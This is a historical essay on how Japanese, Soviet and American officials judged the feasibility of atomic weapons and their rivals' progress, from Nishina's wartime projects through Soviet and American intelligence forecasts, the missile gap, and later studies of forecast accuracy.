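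Yasuda gave the question to Tatsusaburo Suzuki, an officer who had studied physics for two years at Tokyo Imperial University. Suzuki reported in October 1940 that a bomb was possible. According to Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Suzuki also thought Japan had enough uranium at home and overseas. He was badly wrong about the supply. Yamazaki estimates that Japanese territory yielded about a ton at most, while Britain and the United States held some 2,000 tons.

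Nakane (2024), who worked in Nishina's group, remembers General Yasuda as the bomb's keenest promoter and says he invited Riken's physicists to study sessions. But Yasuda was in no hurry. He circulated Suzuki's report within the government without classifying it, and he did not formally commission research from Riken until April 1941. Plokhy's explanation is that Japan had cyclotrons, but its scientists did not fear a foreign bomb and its government saw no threat from one. In Britain, Cherwell thought a bomb project might well fail, but he recommended it because Germany might succeed. Nobody in Tokyo had a comparable reason to fund a project that was unlikely to succeed.

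Nishina's enthusiasm soon faded. Yamazaki thinks Nishina at first expected ordinary uranium to sustain a chain reaction if he could get enough of it. Once his group understood that they would have to separate the isotopes, the task looked impractical. Days after Pearl Harbor, he reportedly told colleagues that Japanese scientists would be ashamed if the end of the war showed their research to be trivial, so they should get on with basic science. When he recruited a young chemist, Kunihiko Kigoshi, he pointed out that uranium work would keep him out of the fighting. He told his staff to turn to war work only in December 1942, when the news from the Pacific had become much worse.

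### The navy's committee

The navy came to the subject separately, through Yoji Ito, an officer who had worked on the magnetron and radar. Ito had already written a paper on military uses of nuclear physics when Japan lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942. Soon afterwards he attended a review of the navy's radar aboard the battleship *Hyuga* and was severely reprimanded. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, then came in to thank the engineers. He told them that Japan could not last a year with conventional weapons and asked them for something revolutionary. On the train back to Tokyo, Ito told a staff officer that he had atomic energy and a death ray in mind.

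Ito organised a committee of physicists and made Nishina its chairman. Nishina was reluctant and asked that the committee not limit itself to nuclear physics, so Ito gave it a vaguer name, the Physics Colloquium. It met about once a month from 8 July 1942 to 6 March 1943.

The usual account of the committee's conclusions appears in a book passage reprinted by the website Weapons and Warfare. The committee considered whether nuclear weapons were possible and whether Japan could spare the resources for them during the war. It decided that they were possible, but that a Japanese project would take at least ten years, half the country's copper production and a tenth of its electricity. It also concluded that neither Germany nor the United States could get quick results. It recommended ending nuclear research and moving the people to other fields, especially radar, where Japan was far behind.

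The meetings were less thorough than this suggests. Yamazaki reports that the first discussion was not very lively, that Nishina spoke about uranium at the second, and that the subject did not come up again until the last meeting, in March 1943, when Seishi Kikuchi of Osaka Imperial University presented a plan for research on fission energy. Yamazaki's account includes no estimate of time or copper, so the famous figures may come from members' later recollections. The forecast about America has better support. In *原子力と産業界*, a talk on the history of the Japanese nuclear industry, Kazuhisa Mori (1988) said that Nishina and others advised the government in 1943 that Japan could not build a bomb and that the United States probably would not manage it during the war. *Atomic Plans Return to Japan* (Guinnessy, 2002) quotes the American weapons physicist Herbert York, who also believed that Nishina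 had said so, though he placed the remark at the end of the project.

Kikuchi's group moved to weapons research rather than ordinary radar. In May 1943 the navy built a 6,600-square-metre laboratory at Shimada to develop weapons from high-power magnetrons. According to Tohoku University, Ito organised it and one of Kikuchi's colleagues was on the staff. This was the death ray Ito had mentioned on the train, an idea that Wilkins had ruled out in Britain in 1935. The Japanese navy gave up the bomb because it would take too long, then put some of the same physicists to work on a weapon that nobody ever made practical, so a general distrust of new technology cannot explain its choice.

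### The army speeds up

That spring Nishina told the army that it could probably make use of fission energy, and that one charge would equal about 18,000 tons of conventional explosive. Yamazaki finds that his group misunderstood how such a bomb would work, but the army could hardly ignore that figure. Yasuda, who by now headed the army's air headquarters, persuaded the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, to put the headquarters in charge of the work. In September 1943 Yasuda made Riken's work the only research project the headquarters ran directly, and gave it priority for materials. The project was named Ni-Go, after the first syllable of Nishina's name. Weapons and Warfare also attributes the army's new urgency to rumours that Germany and the United States were both working on a bomb.

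The navy's committee gave up on the bomb and the army stepped up its work within about six months of each other, on advice from the same physicist. The services disliked each other and did most of their atomic research apart, so nobody had to reconcile the two decisions. Money and priority did not make the army's officers better informed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that when Nishina's military liaison, Major General Nobuuji, heard that a bomb would need ten kilograms of uranium, he asked why the army should not simply use ten kilograms of ordinary explosive.

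The navy was itself inconsistent. While Ito's committee was meeting, another branch of the navy commissioned research from Bunsaku Arakatsu, a physicist at Kyoto Imperial University. That branch had become interested after a German explosives journal published an article in November 1940 about an American "super-explosive" made from uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bunsaku Arakatsu*, Arakatsu doubted that anyone could finish a bomb in time for the war, and the navy replied that it could use the bomb in the next one. (Yamazaki attributes the doubt to Arakatsu's colleague Kiichi Kimura.) The project, later called F-Go, started with less than $80,000 and consisted mostly of basic research. Naval officers ended it at a meeting beside Lake Biwa on 21 July 1945, five days after the first American bomb test, saying they could do nothing without uranium ore.

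Rivalry between the army and navy wasted some of Japan's scarce resources. The army searched for ore in Korea and had schoolchildren dig for it in Fukushima, while the navy bought about 100 kilograms of uranium oxide on the Shanghai black market. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a US Defense Department study, describes similar disorder in Japanese radar research, which was uncoordinated even within each service. But a single project would have failed too. Japan spent about one four-hundredth as much as the United States, according to Yamazaki in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Was Japan trying to develop an atomic bomb?*

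Suzuki disagreed, later telling The Christian Science Monitor (*JAPAN EYED BOMB, FAVORED USING IT*) that with more money his team of 50 could have built a bomb within a year. Ni-Go's record makes this very hard to believe. Between July 1944 and early 1945 the group ran six trials of its separation equipment and detected no separation. Fire destroyed the apparatus after an air raid in April 1945.

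The length of the work does not show that the physicists expected it to succeed, because some had other reasons to take part. Arakatsu said after the war that he had accepted the navy's commission partly to keep good young researchers away from the front. The theorist Mitsuo Taketani felt no guilt about helping Ni-Go, the army's project, because he thought Japanese industry could not build a bomb. When the political police arrested him in 1944 for his left-wing connections, his place in the project got him released. Yamazaki compares these cases to a Russian historian's account of a "nuclear shield", in which Soviet physicists used weapons work to protect themselves from purges.

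### How Japan misjudged America

If the committee did produce the figures that the usual account gives, its estimate of the effort was quite good. American power stations generated roughly seven times as much electricity as Japan's, so a plant that took a tenth of Japan's supply would have taken about 1.5 per cent of America's, which is close to what Oak Ridge used. When the Americans ran short of copper, the Treasury lent them more than 13,000 tonnes of silver as a substitute. The committee therefore had most of what it needed for a correct forecast, and had only to consider how the same demands would affect a much larger economy.

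According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), the Japanese committee reasoned that neither Germany nor the United States had enough spare industrial capacity to build a bomb. That was about right for Germany but far off for the United States, where the programme took only a small part of war spending. The committee seems to have assumed that any country at war was as stretched as Japan. This was an unusual kind of mirror-imaging, because the members were well aware that the United States was richer. They missed how little a project that would have crippled Japan would burden the United States.

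Weapons and Warfare suggests that most of the members had probably never been to America. This can't be the whole explanation, because their chairman, Nishina, had good contacts there. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Yoshio Nishina* notes that Ernest Lawrence helped him buy an electromagnet from an American company and hosted some of his assistants in 1940. Nishina knew how well equipped American physicists were, but he had less reason to know what American factories could do. Yamamoto, who had studied at Harvard and served as naval attaché in Washington, did know what they could do, and before the war he told the prime minister that he could promise nothing after the first year or so.

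The army's version of the mistake is better documented. On 15 May 1945 Nishina decided to stop the work at Riken, and the army agreed. In a report that Yamazaki quotes, an army research institute reasoned that separating uranium was almost impossible, so the enemy could not use uranium's energy for the time being either, and Japan could safely stop. The institute had treated a failure with one small apparatus in Tokyo as evidence about every other country. The United States tested its first bomb two months after Nishina's decision.

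A better forecast would not have given Japan a bomb, and Weapons and Warfare argues that it would not have changed anything else, because Japan's leaders would not accept total surrender and some officers wanted to fight on even after Nagasaki. That may be right, but a warning would at least have given ministers who already wanted peace an argument to use.

On the morning of 7 August 1945 a journalist showed Nishina a translation of President Truman's announcement about Hiroshima, which gave the bomb's power as more than 20,000 tons of TNT. This was close to his own group's estimate of 18,000 tons, and Nishina felt that the claim might be true. The match was a coincidence, since his group's estimate rested on a wrong idea of the bomb. The next day he flew over the city and saw the damage, and at the airfield he saw guards with burns on their faces and hands. On 10 August the army's investigators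 reported that the weapon had been an atomic bomb.

### A newspaper cutting reaches Moscow

The Soviet government first took an official interest in uranium because of a newspaper article. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story by William Laurence, who feared a German bomb and wrote that every German scientist in the field had orders to drop everything else and work on uranium. The German project actually stayed small. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, sent the article to his father Vladimir, an eminent mineralogist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By Plokhy's account, the elder Vernadsky and his colleague Vitaly Khlopin wrote to the Academy and then to a deputy premier, and by the end of July the Academy had a Commission on the Uranium Problem, headed by Khlopin.

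Soviet physicists were good enough to reach the right answer without help. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history, describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton studied Peierls's published paper on critical mass in Leningrad. In 1941 they estimated the critical mass at about ten kilograms, the same figure as the MAUD committee, but Germany invaded before they could publish the result.

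The officials who had to decide expected atomic energy to take much longer. In October 1940 two young physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, proposed a uranium bomb to the Defence Commissariat, whose experts turned it down in January 1941. Khlopin also rejected the proposal that April, calling atomic energy "a more or less distant aim" and "not a problem of the present day". Thomson's committee in London approved its report three months later. By then the German army was deep inside the Soviet Union and nearly all Soviet work on uranium had stopped. Igor Kurchatov, a leading nuclear physicist from Leningrad, began working to protect submarines from magnetic mines.

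### A year in the files

According to Ord, the Soviet agent John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Holloway says that the material reached Moscow in October and gives two reasons why nobody acted on it. The Germans were advancing on the city, and a bomb that might be ready in two or three years could not help to stop them. Also, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, received the report and did not trust it.

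Beria suspected that the material from his British agents was too good to be genuine. A KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) wrote that Beria thought the enemy was trying to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on work that "had no future". According to The Independent, he told one intelligence adviser that if the reports were disinformation he would put them all in the cellar. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* describes much the same reaction to the reports of 1941.

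The suspicion was reasonable, since a country could harm a rival by convincing it that a very expensive weapon was possible. But Soviet physicists could have told Beria whether the science was sound, and he let a year go by without asking them. When officials finally showed the British findings to Kurchatov, in October or November 1942, he quickly reported that very good physicists had written them and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Briggs had made much the same mistake with the British findings in Washington.

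The people with authority thus could not judge the evidence they had, and it did not reach those who could. The New York Review of Books reports that even when Stalin was making up his mind in 1942, he consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence.

A review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, disputes this portrait of Beria, arguing that he began and directed the atomic espionage himself and was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the British and American plans, in early 1942. The two accounts are compatible. Beria could have collected the reports and passed them to Stalin while still doubting them, and if he feared a trap, he had good reason not to recommend spending money.

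Stalin was also wary of the atomic reports. Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* compares Stalin's response to them with his response to the warnings of a German invasion in 1941. Stanford University's summary of the chapter says that his attitude nearly led to disaster in 1941 but that he was "undoubtedly correct" about the bomb. That is fair if it means that the Soviet Union could not have afforded a crash programme in 1942, but it does not excuse leaving the report unread by any physicist, which saved no resources.

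### The missing names

Georgy Flerov, a former student of Kurchatov's, came to suspect an American project without help from spies. While serving in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's short profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says that he concluded Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge that Soviet research resume.

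Ord dates the Soviet discovery of the missing names to 1940, which does not fit the letter. American physicists began to hold back papers on uranium that year, largely because Szilard pressed them to, so 1940 is probably when the silence began and 1942 when Flerov noticed it. The date matters because Flerov's inference was right by 1942 but would have been wrong in 1940, when the American programme had hardly begun and physicists were keeping quiet because they feared Germany.

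Japanese officials had also noticed the missing papers. The navy's committee took this as a sign that the Americans were probably trying to build a bomb, but still judged that they would fail. Missing papers could show that somebody thought the subject important but not how far the work had got, so each reader estimated American progress from what he already believed about the United States.

Russian accounts often give Flerov's letter the main credit for restarting the work, while Holloway gives more weight to information about German research that reached Stalin separately. On 28 September 1942, in the second month of the Battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed a directive ordering research into whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Abram Ioffe had drafted it in detail.

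American efforts at secrecy also revealed information after the war. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth report, partly to define what its scientists could safely discuss. The first version included a sentence about a technical problem that the Americans had meant to keep secret, and they cut it from the second. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Holloway adds that Soviet intelligence knew American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to come under Soviet occupation. The removal kept the material out of Soviet hands but also showed how much the Americans valued it.

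### What Hiroshima changed

When Kurchatov took charge of the project in early 1943, he doubted that it could produce anything during the war and wondered whether he should be doing something more useful. Ord puts its size that year at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Recruitment was slow because every other war job had priority. Beria took over responsibility for the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at the end of 1944, and the work sped up a little. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people.

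| Date | What Moscow learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1940 | A newspaper report of German and American uranium research | Set up a commission in July |
| Autumn 1941 | The MAUD committee's findings | Nothing |
| 1942 | Flerov's warning and reports of foreign work | Ordered a feasibility study in September |
| 1943–July 1945 | Detailed reports on the American project | Expanded a small laboratory |
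| August 1945 | The destruction of Hiroshima | Made the bomb the state's first priority |

By the summer of 1945 Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American bomb project. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says that Kurchatov clearly understood American progress. Agents had reported that the first test would take place around 10 July, though they predicted an explosion several times smaller than the real one. Carnegie Quarterly says that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for Moscow inside the project, also reported the plan to use the bomb on Japan. But Holloway, whose research that article is based on, said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan.

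Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in late July that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet officials who attended wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then spoke of speeding up the Soviet bomb project. But he did not change his plans for entering the war against Japan until Hiroshima, when he moved the attack forward by 48 hours for fear that Japan would surrender first. On 20 August he signed a decree that put the bomb project under a special committee chaired by Beria. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

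Ord cites the Soviet response to Hiroshima as evidence of the value of a single bit of information, that a bomb could be built. But Kurchatov had been convinced of this since 1942 and learned little about the physics from Hiroshima. The bombing mattered much more to Stalin and Beria, who could not check a physicist's argument and did not trust their spies, because no intelligence service could have faked a ruined city. The bomb's effect on Japan also made its political value obvious, and Stalin feared that the Americans would use it to shape the peace.

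The end of the war also freed people and materials, so proof that the bomb worked was not the only thing that changed that August. But Germany's surrender three months earlier was followed only by the request for 400 more staff. The effect of Hiroshima is harder to separate from that of the American test in July, since less than four weeks passed between Truman's remark and Stalin's decree.

Stalin committed himself to the bomb before his officials had solved their worst problem, the supply of uranium, and this is the clearest sign that Soviet judgment had changed. In August 1945 Soviet officials had found about 100 tons of oxide hidden in Germany and knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia, but they did not know where most of the uranium would come from. Japanese naval officers had closed F-Go for lack of ore a month earlier. The Soviet government instead searched for more ore, and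 found large deposits in its zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

Beria remained distrustful after Hiroshima, and he now doubted his own scientists. When Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. For the bomb test of August 1949, he had a physicist on hand who had watched the American tests of 1946 as an official observer. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove over to ask the physicist whether it had looked the same.

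Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so by his schedule the 1949 test was two years late. The American analysts who had expected it in mid-1953 were alarmed that it came so soon.

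## Judging what rivals could do, 1941–1961

American officials overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb until late 1944, and then underestimated the Soviet Union's until September 1949. Many of the same people made both mistakes. General Groves, who led the Manhattan Project and also ran atomic intelligence from the autumn of 1943, held strong views on both countries.

### Fear of a German bomb

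The fear had good grounds. Germans had discovered fission, the German army had taken over a leading physics institute, and Germany was collecting heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. The only use Allied scientists could think of for heavy water was to help start a chain reaction in uranium, according to The New York Review of Books. Many of these scientists had also studied in Germany and admired their teachers. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for Groves, said the Manhattan Project "was built on fear", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

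A false alarm also had fairly minor consequences, as the political scientist Joshua Rovner points out in *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues. The United States was already committed to destroying the German army and removing Hitler, so suspecting a bomb that did not exist required little extra effort. Still, the mistake led the Allies to launch three commando raids and send 140 bombers against the Norwegian plant between October 1942 and February 1944, and Norwegian civilians died in the attacks.

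Some people in Britain had doubts early on. British intelligence officers asked Rudolf Peierls, through an intermediary, how they could find out what German physicists were doing, and he sent them a list of people to watch, starting with Heisenberg. Peierls told the American Institute of Physics that the officers found this peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving the country. Peierls decided to investigate for himself and went through the German journals with help from Klaus Fuchs, who was also spying for Moscow.

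One journal listed each term's physics lectures at every German university. Peierls trusted the lists because people nearby would have noticed if a university advertised lectures that nobody gave. Nearly all the physicists were in their usual places teaching their usual subjects, unlike physicists in Britain or the United States. But Heisenberg was not lecturing, and a student at Leipzig had thanked a different professor for help with a paper on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg. Some other physicists were writing summaries of papers on isotope separation. Peierls correctly concluded that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

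Groves's staff discounted evidence against a German bomb project. German physicists were still publishing on subjects that American censors had closed, and the Americans supposed that Germany was pretending to be careless to mislead them. British codebreakers had found no sign of a bomb project in the German messages they read, but the Americans gave this little weight because they could not see the messages themselves. In Russia, Georgy Flerov had correctly inferred an American project from missing papers. By the same reasoning, the papers Germans kept publishing should have counted against a German project. Because Groves's staff treated German silence as good security and German openness as deception, almost nothing they learned from outside Germany could have reassured them.

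Someone in London may have known as early as 1942 that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb. In *The Griffin* (1986), Arnold Kramish claims that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for the British secret service, reported the decision. A conference abstract, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, notes that this claim is thinly documented and that Rosbaud's name hardly appears anywhere else.

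### The Alsos mission

In the autumn of 1943 Groves created the Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the advancing armies and find out what nuclear work Germany had done. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists. He had no first-hand knowledge of the American project, so he could question prisoners without giving anything away.

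The first clues came from Italy, where two physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, guessed that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. In France and the Netherlands, Goudsmit found a few clues pointing to the university at Strasbourg, according to HistoryNet. The team reached the city with the American army in November 1944. The German scientists there would not talk, but the team found a large collection of their papers. After reading them, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes him. Alsos collected some 400 secret German reports, and Popp and colleagues stress that it never found even a preliminary stage of bomb development.

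Vannevar Bush and Groves accepted the Strasbourg evidence quickly, but American intelligence kept checking. In December 1944 it sent Moe Berg, a baseball player turned spy, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and was prepared to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that Germany was close to a bomb. He decided that it was not and did not shoot.

The finding did not slow the Manhattan Project. By November 1944 the government had spent most of the money, and the first large reactor at Hanford had started up two months earlier. The planned target had also changed, since Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September that the bomb might be used against Japan. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual change in the bomb's purpose, from deterring Germany to striking first. He thinks scientists such as Szilard seem to have changed their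 minds only because the project's goals changed. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Los Alamos bomb laboratory because Germany had no bomb.

Timothy McDonnell, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that as Germany neared defeat, officials' main reason for building bombs shifted from Hitler to the possibility that Stalin would become an enemy. Alsos also shifted its priorities, to keeping German scientists and materials out of Soviet hands.

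### How long would Stalin need?

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from about five years to never.

| Who | When | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Many American physicists | 1945 | 1950 or 1951 |
| Groves | 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| President Truman | After 1945 | Never |
| Intelligence agencies | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA | July 1949 | Not before mid-1951 |
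| CIA | 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| What happened | | 29 August 1949 |

The last forecast came three weeks after the test.

Vince Houghton's dissertation, *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), examines the thinking behind these figures. Groves relied most on what he knew American industry had needed to do. In May 1945 he telephoned a manager at DuPont, which had built Hanford. The manager had seen a DuPont ammonia plant in Moscow run so badly that the workers "allowed machinery to pound itself to death", and he doubted that the Soviet Union could ever copy Hanford. On 1 June executives from four of the project's contractors gave their views to the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy.

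Their figures did not support a forecast of 20 years. DuPont's president thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if it already had the basic plans. The vice-president of Union Carbide, which ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, estimated ten years for a plant of that kind, but as little as three if spies supplied the information. Spies did supply a great deal, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which Hanford produced. DuPont's estimate was therefore the most relevant one Groves heard, and it was about right, but he came away more confident that the Soviet Union would need more than a decade.

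In June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within ten years even with complete American blueprints. He joked that its scientists would waste a couple of years "searching suspiciously for a gimmick in the plans". Beria had in fact suspected a trap in 1941, and his suspicion delayed the Soviet project by about a year. *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014) calls Groves's forecast a classic case of mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that Soviet engineers would have to do everything the way the Americans had.

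Groves also counted on the Soviet Union being short of uranium. He knew of no rich deposits there, and from 1944 he ran an Anglo-American trust that bought up ore elsewhere. But the Soviet Union had plenty of low-grade ore, and Houghton argues that Groves did not understand that this ore would suffice, though it took longer to refine.

Other Americans believed that a dictatorship would be bad at science. They could point to Soviet biology, where Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the country's leading geneticist had died in prison. Germany seemed to be another example. In *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit blamed the failure of German physics largely on totalitarian government and warned that the problem was not peculiar to Germany. Bush agreed, writing in *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949) that the Russians lacked "the resourcefulness of free men". But both men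 were generalising from a German project held back mainly by a lack of money and urgency, and Stalin gave his physicists both after Hiroshima.

During the war, American intelligence made no serious effort to find out whether Japan was building a bomb, because officials thought, correctly, that Japan had too little uranium, too little industry and too few physicists. They gave similar reasons for doubting that the Soviet Union could build one, though it had far more people and territory than Japan.

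The forecasts also grew longer as the first Soviet bomb came closer. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported that officials had reassessed Soviet prospects and no longer felt the urgency of 1945. Bush wrote in 1949 that opinion now favoured a longer estimate than it had just after the war. Officials had little new evidence from inside the Soviet Union to justify the change. Four years without a Soviet bomb may have made the danger feel more remote.

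American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test in early September 1949. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, at first refused to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb and suggested that a reactor had blown up. Truman also had doubts, even after a panel chaired by Bush confirmed the finding. He announced the test on 23 September.

The following month CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the agency's earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb had been only a few months off. The committee discussed at length why the bomb had come so soon. Houghton counts six explanations, none of them the ability of Soviet scientists. The members were partly right, since spies had helped and the Soviet project had begun before 1945, but they were wrong to suppose that captured Germans had done most of the work.

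Nancy Gallagher, who also wrote for the roundtable, thinks the forecasts suited people who wanted to keep the American monopoly. In 1946 a government committee that relied heavily on Oppenheimer proposed an international body to run all the dangerous parts of nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, changed the plan in ways that made a Soviet refusal certain. Gallagher argues that he saw no need to compromise because he, like Groves, expected the United States to find a defence against atomic weapons before the Soviet Union had any. The forecast made it easy for the United States not to try the original plan, though Stalin might well have refused that too.

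### Did central control make the difference?

Houghton argues that US atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it during the war, from collecting information to briefing the president, and failed against the Soviet Union because the government broke up his organisation afterwards. Several agencies then gathered scraps of information and did not share them. Houghton published the argument as a book, *The Nuclear Spies*, in 2019, and none of the three reviewers in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues accepted it.

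McDonnell's objection is the simplest. The Americans became sure about Germany's bomb program only after they had invaded and the Alsos mission could question scientists and read their papers. They could not send a similar mission to the Soviet Union.

Rovner adds that central control helps only if someone has a better answer that fails to reach the top. He finds no such answer inside the government in the late 1940s. Those who had one were mostly university physicists, and officials had stopped listening to them because the physicists wanted international control of atomic energy and many officials doubted their loyalty. Rovner also thinks that an organisation created to find a German bomb was likely to see signs of one. British codebreakers and the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime spy agency, had broader duties and may have sensed the truth months before Strasbourg.

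The CIA's analysts received the reports from the German chemical works but discounted them, so poor sharing did not cause that mistake. Also, had Groves kept control after the war, the official estimate might have moved towards his 15 to 20 years, which was much worse than the divided agencies' estimate.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next year American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in service by 1960 and 500 by 1962. American missiles were behind schedule. Critics of President Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

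By September 1961 American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the true number was four, when the United States had about 40 missiles.

The analysts had little direct evidence. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the agencies estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make if the government wanted them badly enough. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, he had decided to build only a few of the first model, which was huge and clumsy, and wait for a better one. The analysts had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb, failing to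 foresee how much Stalin would sacrifice for it. Two Soviet surprises in eight years had probably made them reluctant to underestimate the country again.

Money and politics sustained the high estimates. The Air Force, which would receive most of the new American missiles, argued for higher figures than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds. Democrats could use the supposed missile gap against Eisenhower, a Republican. He doubted that the gap existed, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he would not make them public. The Corona satellites, which returned their first film in August 1960, eventually showed that the Soviet lead did not exist. The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. As in November 1944, evidence that a rival was weaker than feared came too late to change a programme that had gained other supporters.

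### Counting the errors

A few researchers have tried to measure how often such judgments were right. The most detailed study, Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (*International Organization*, 2021), examines 199 testable forecasts of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. They come from National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments of the American intelligence agencies, from seven years between 1957 and 1966, and most looked ten years ahead. Miller counted a forecast as correct if the analysts gave a country better than even odds of doing something and it did, or worse than even odds and it did not. He left out 54 others that used words such as "could" or "might", because no outcome could contradict them.

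Almost 80 per cent of the forecasts were correct, and most of the false alarms came early. These counts follow from the percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable forecasts | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 | 135 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |

In the 1950s the analysts did no better than a coin toss, and they were overconfident. Only six of the 14 forecasts they treated as certain came true, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s. Most of the early false alarms concerned friendly countries such as West Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada.

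Miller thinks the analysts learned from their mistakes, because their forecasts improved most for countries they had singled out in 1958 as needing more intelligence work. He also tests other explanations. Kennedy took more interest in the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already jumped by 1960. The Corona satellites mostly photographed other countries' programmes. Changes in senior staff are also an unlikely explanation, since eight of the 13 members of the 1957 supervising board were still there in both 1958 and 1960. The case for learning is good, but the 199 forecasts are not fully independent, because the same analysts judged the same countries repeatedly.

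The forecasts also concerned what governments wanted, and most of the countries were open to American visitors. An analyst who correctly judges whether Sweden wants a bomb may still misjudge how fast a closed country can build one.

Alexander Montgomery's research comes closer to that question. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a magazine report of 2010, Montgomery compared American estimates with the actual progress of 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. He later published a fuller version with Adam Mount as *Misestimation* (2014). Montgomery's main explanation is that existing policy distorted the analysis. His leading example was North Korea, where American warnings about a secret uranium programme grew louder as relations got worse. That example became weaker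 in November 2010, soon after the magazine report, when North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working hall of some 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Politics may have affected the timing of the American warnings even though the programme was real.

In the economics working paper *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, Latham looked for the same influence in estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. He compared secret American reports with figures that became available after the Cold War, and found that the reports overstated the Soviet arsenal more under more hawkish presidents. He measured hawkishness by comparing the wording of each president's defence speeches with that of liberal and conservative members of Congress. He used only speeches from before the president had access to secret intelligence, so that the reports could not have shaped the speeches. Forecasts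 for more distant years were more biased.

Latham argues that presidents think better of intelligence chiefs who confirm what they already believe, and that the chiefs know this, so nobody needs to order a false report. He admits he cannot fully rule out that hawkish presidents governed when relations were tense, and that the tension itself made analysts more fearful. The missile gap also fits his account poorly, because the agencies kept giving high figures to a president who doubted them.

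Overestimates were therefore probably more common than underestimates until the late 1950s. The Soviet atomic test surprised American officials in 1949, but they also imagined a German bomb, a Soviet missile force and several allied nuclear powers that never appeared. Underestimates seem to have been the more common error after that. Misses outnumbered false alarms in Miller's forecasts from 1960, and Bollfrass also found that underestimates of other countries' progress have outnumbered overestimates since then. By contrast, Montgomery found overestimates for nine of 16 countries, but counting by country means that a single exaggerated report could weigh as much as a long series of correct ones.

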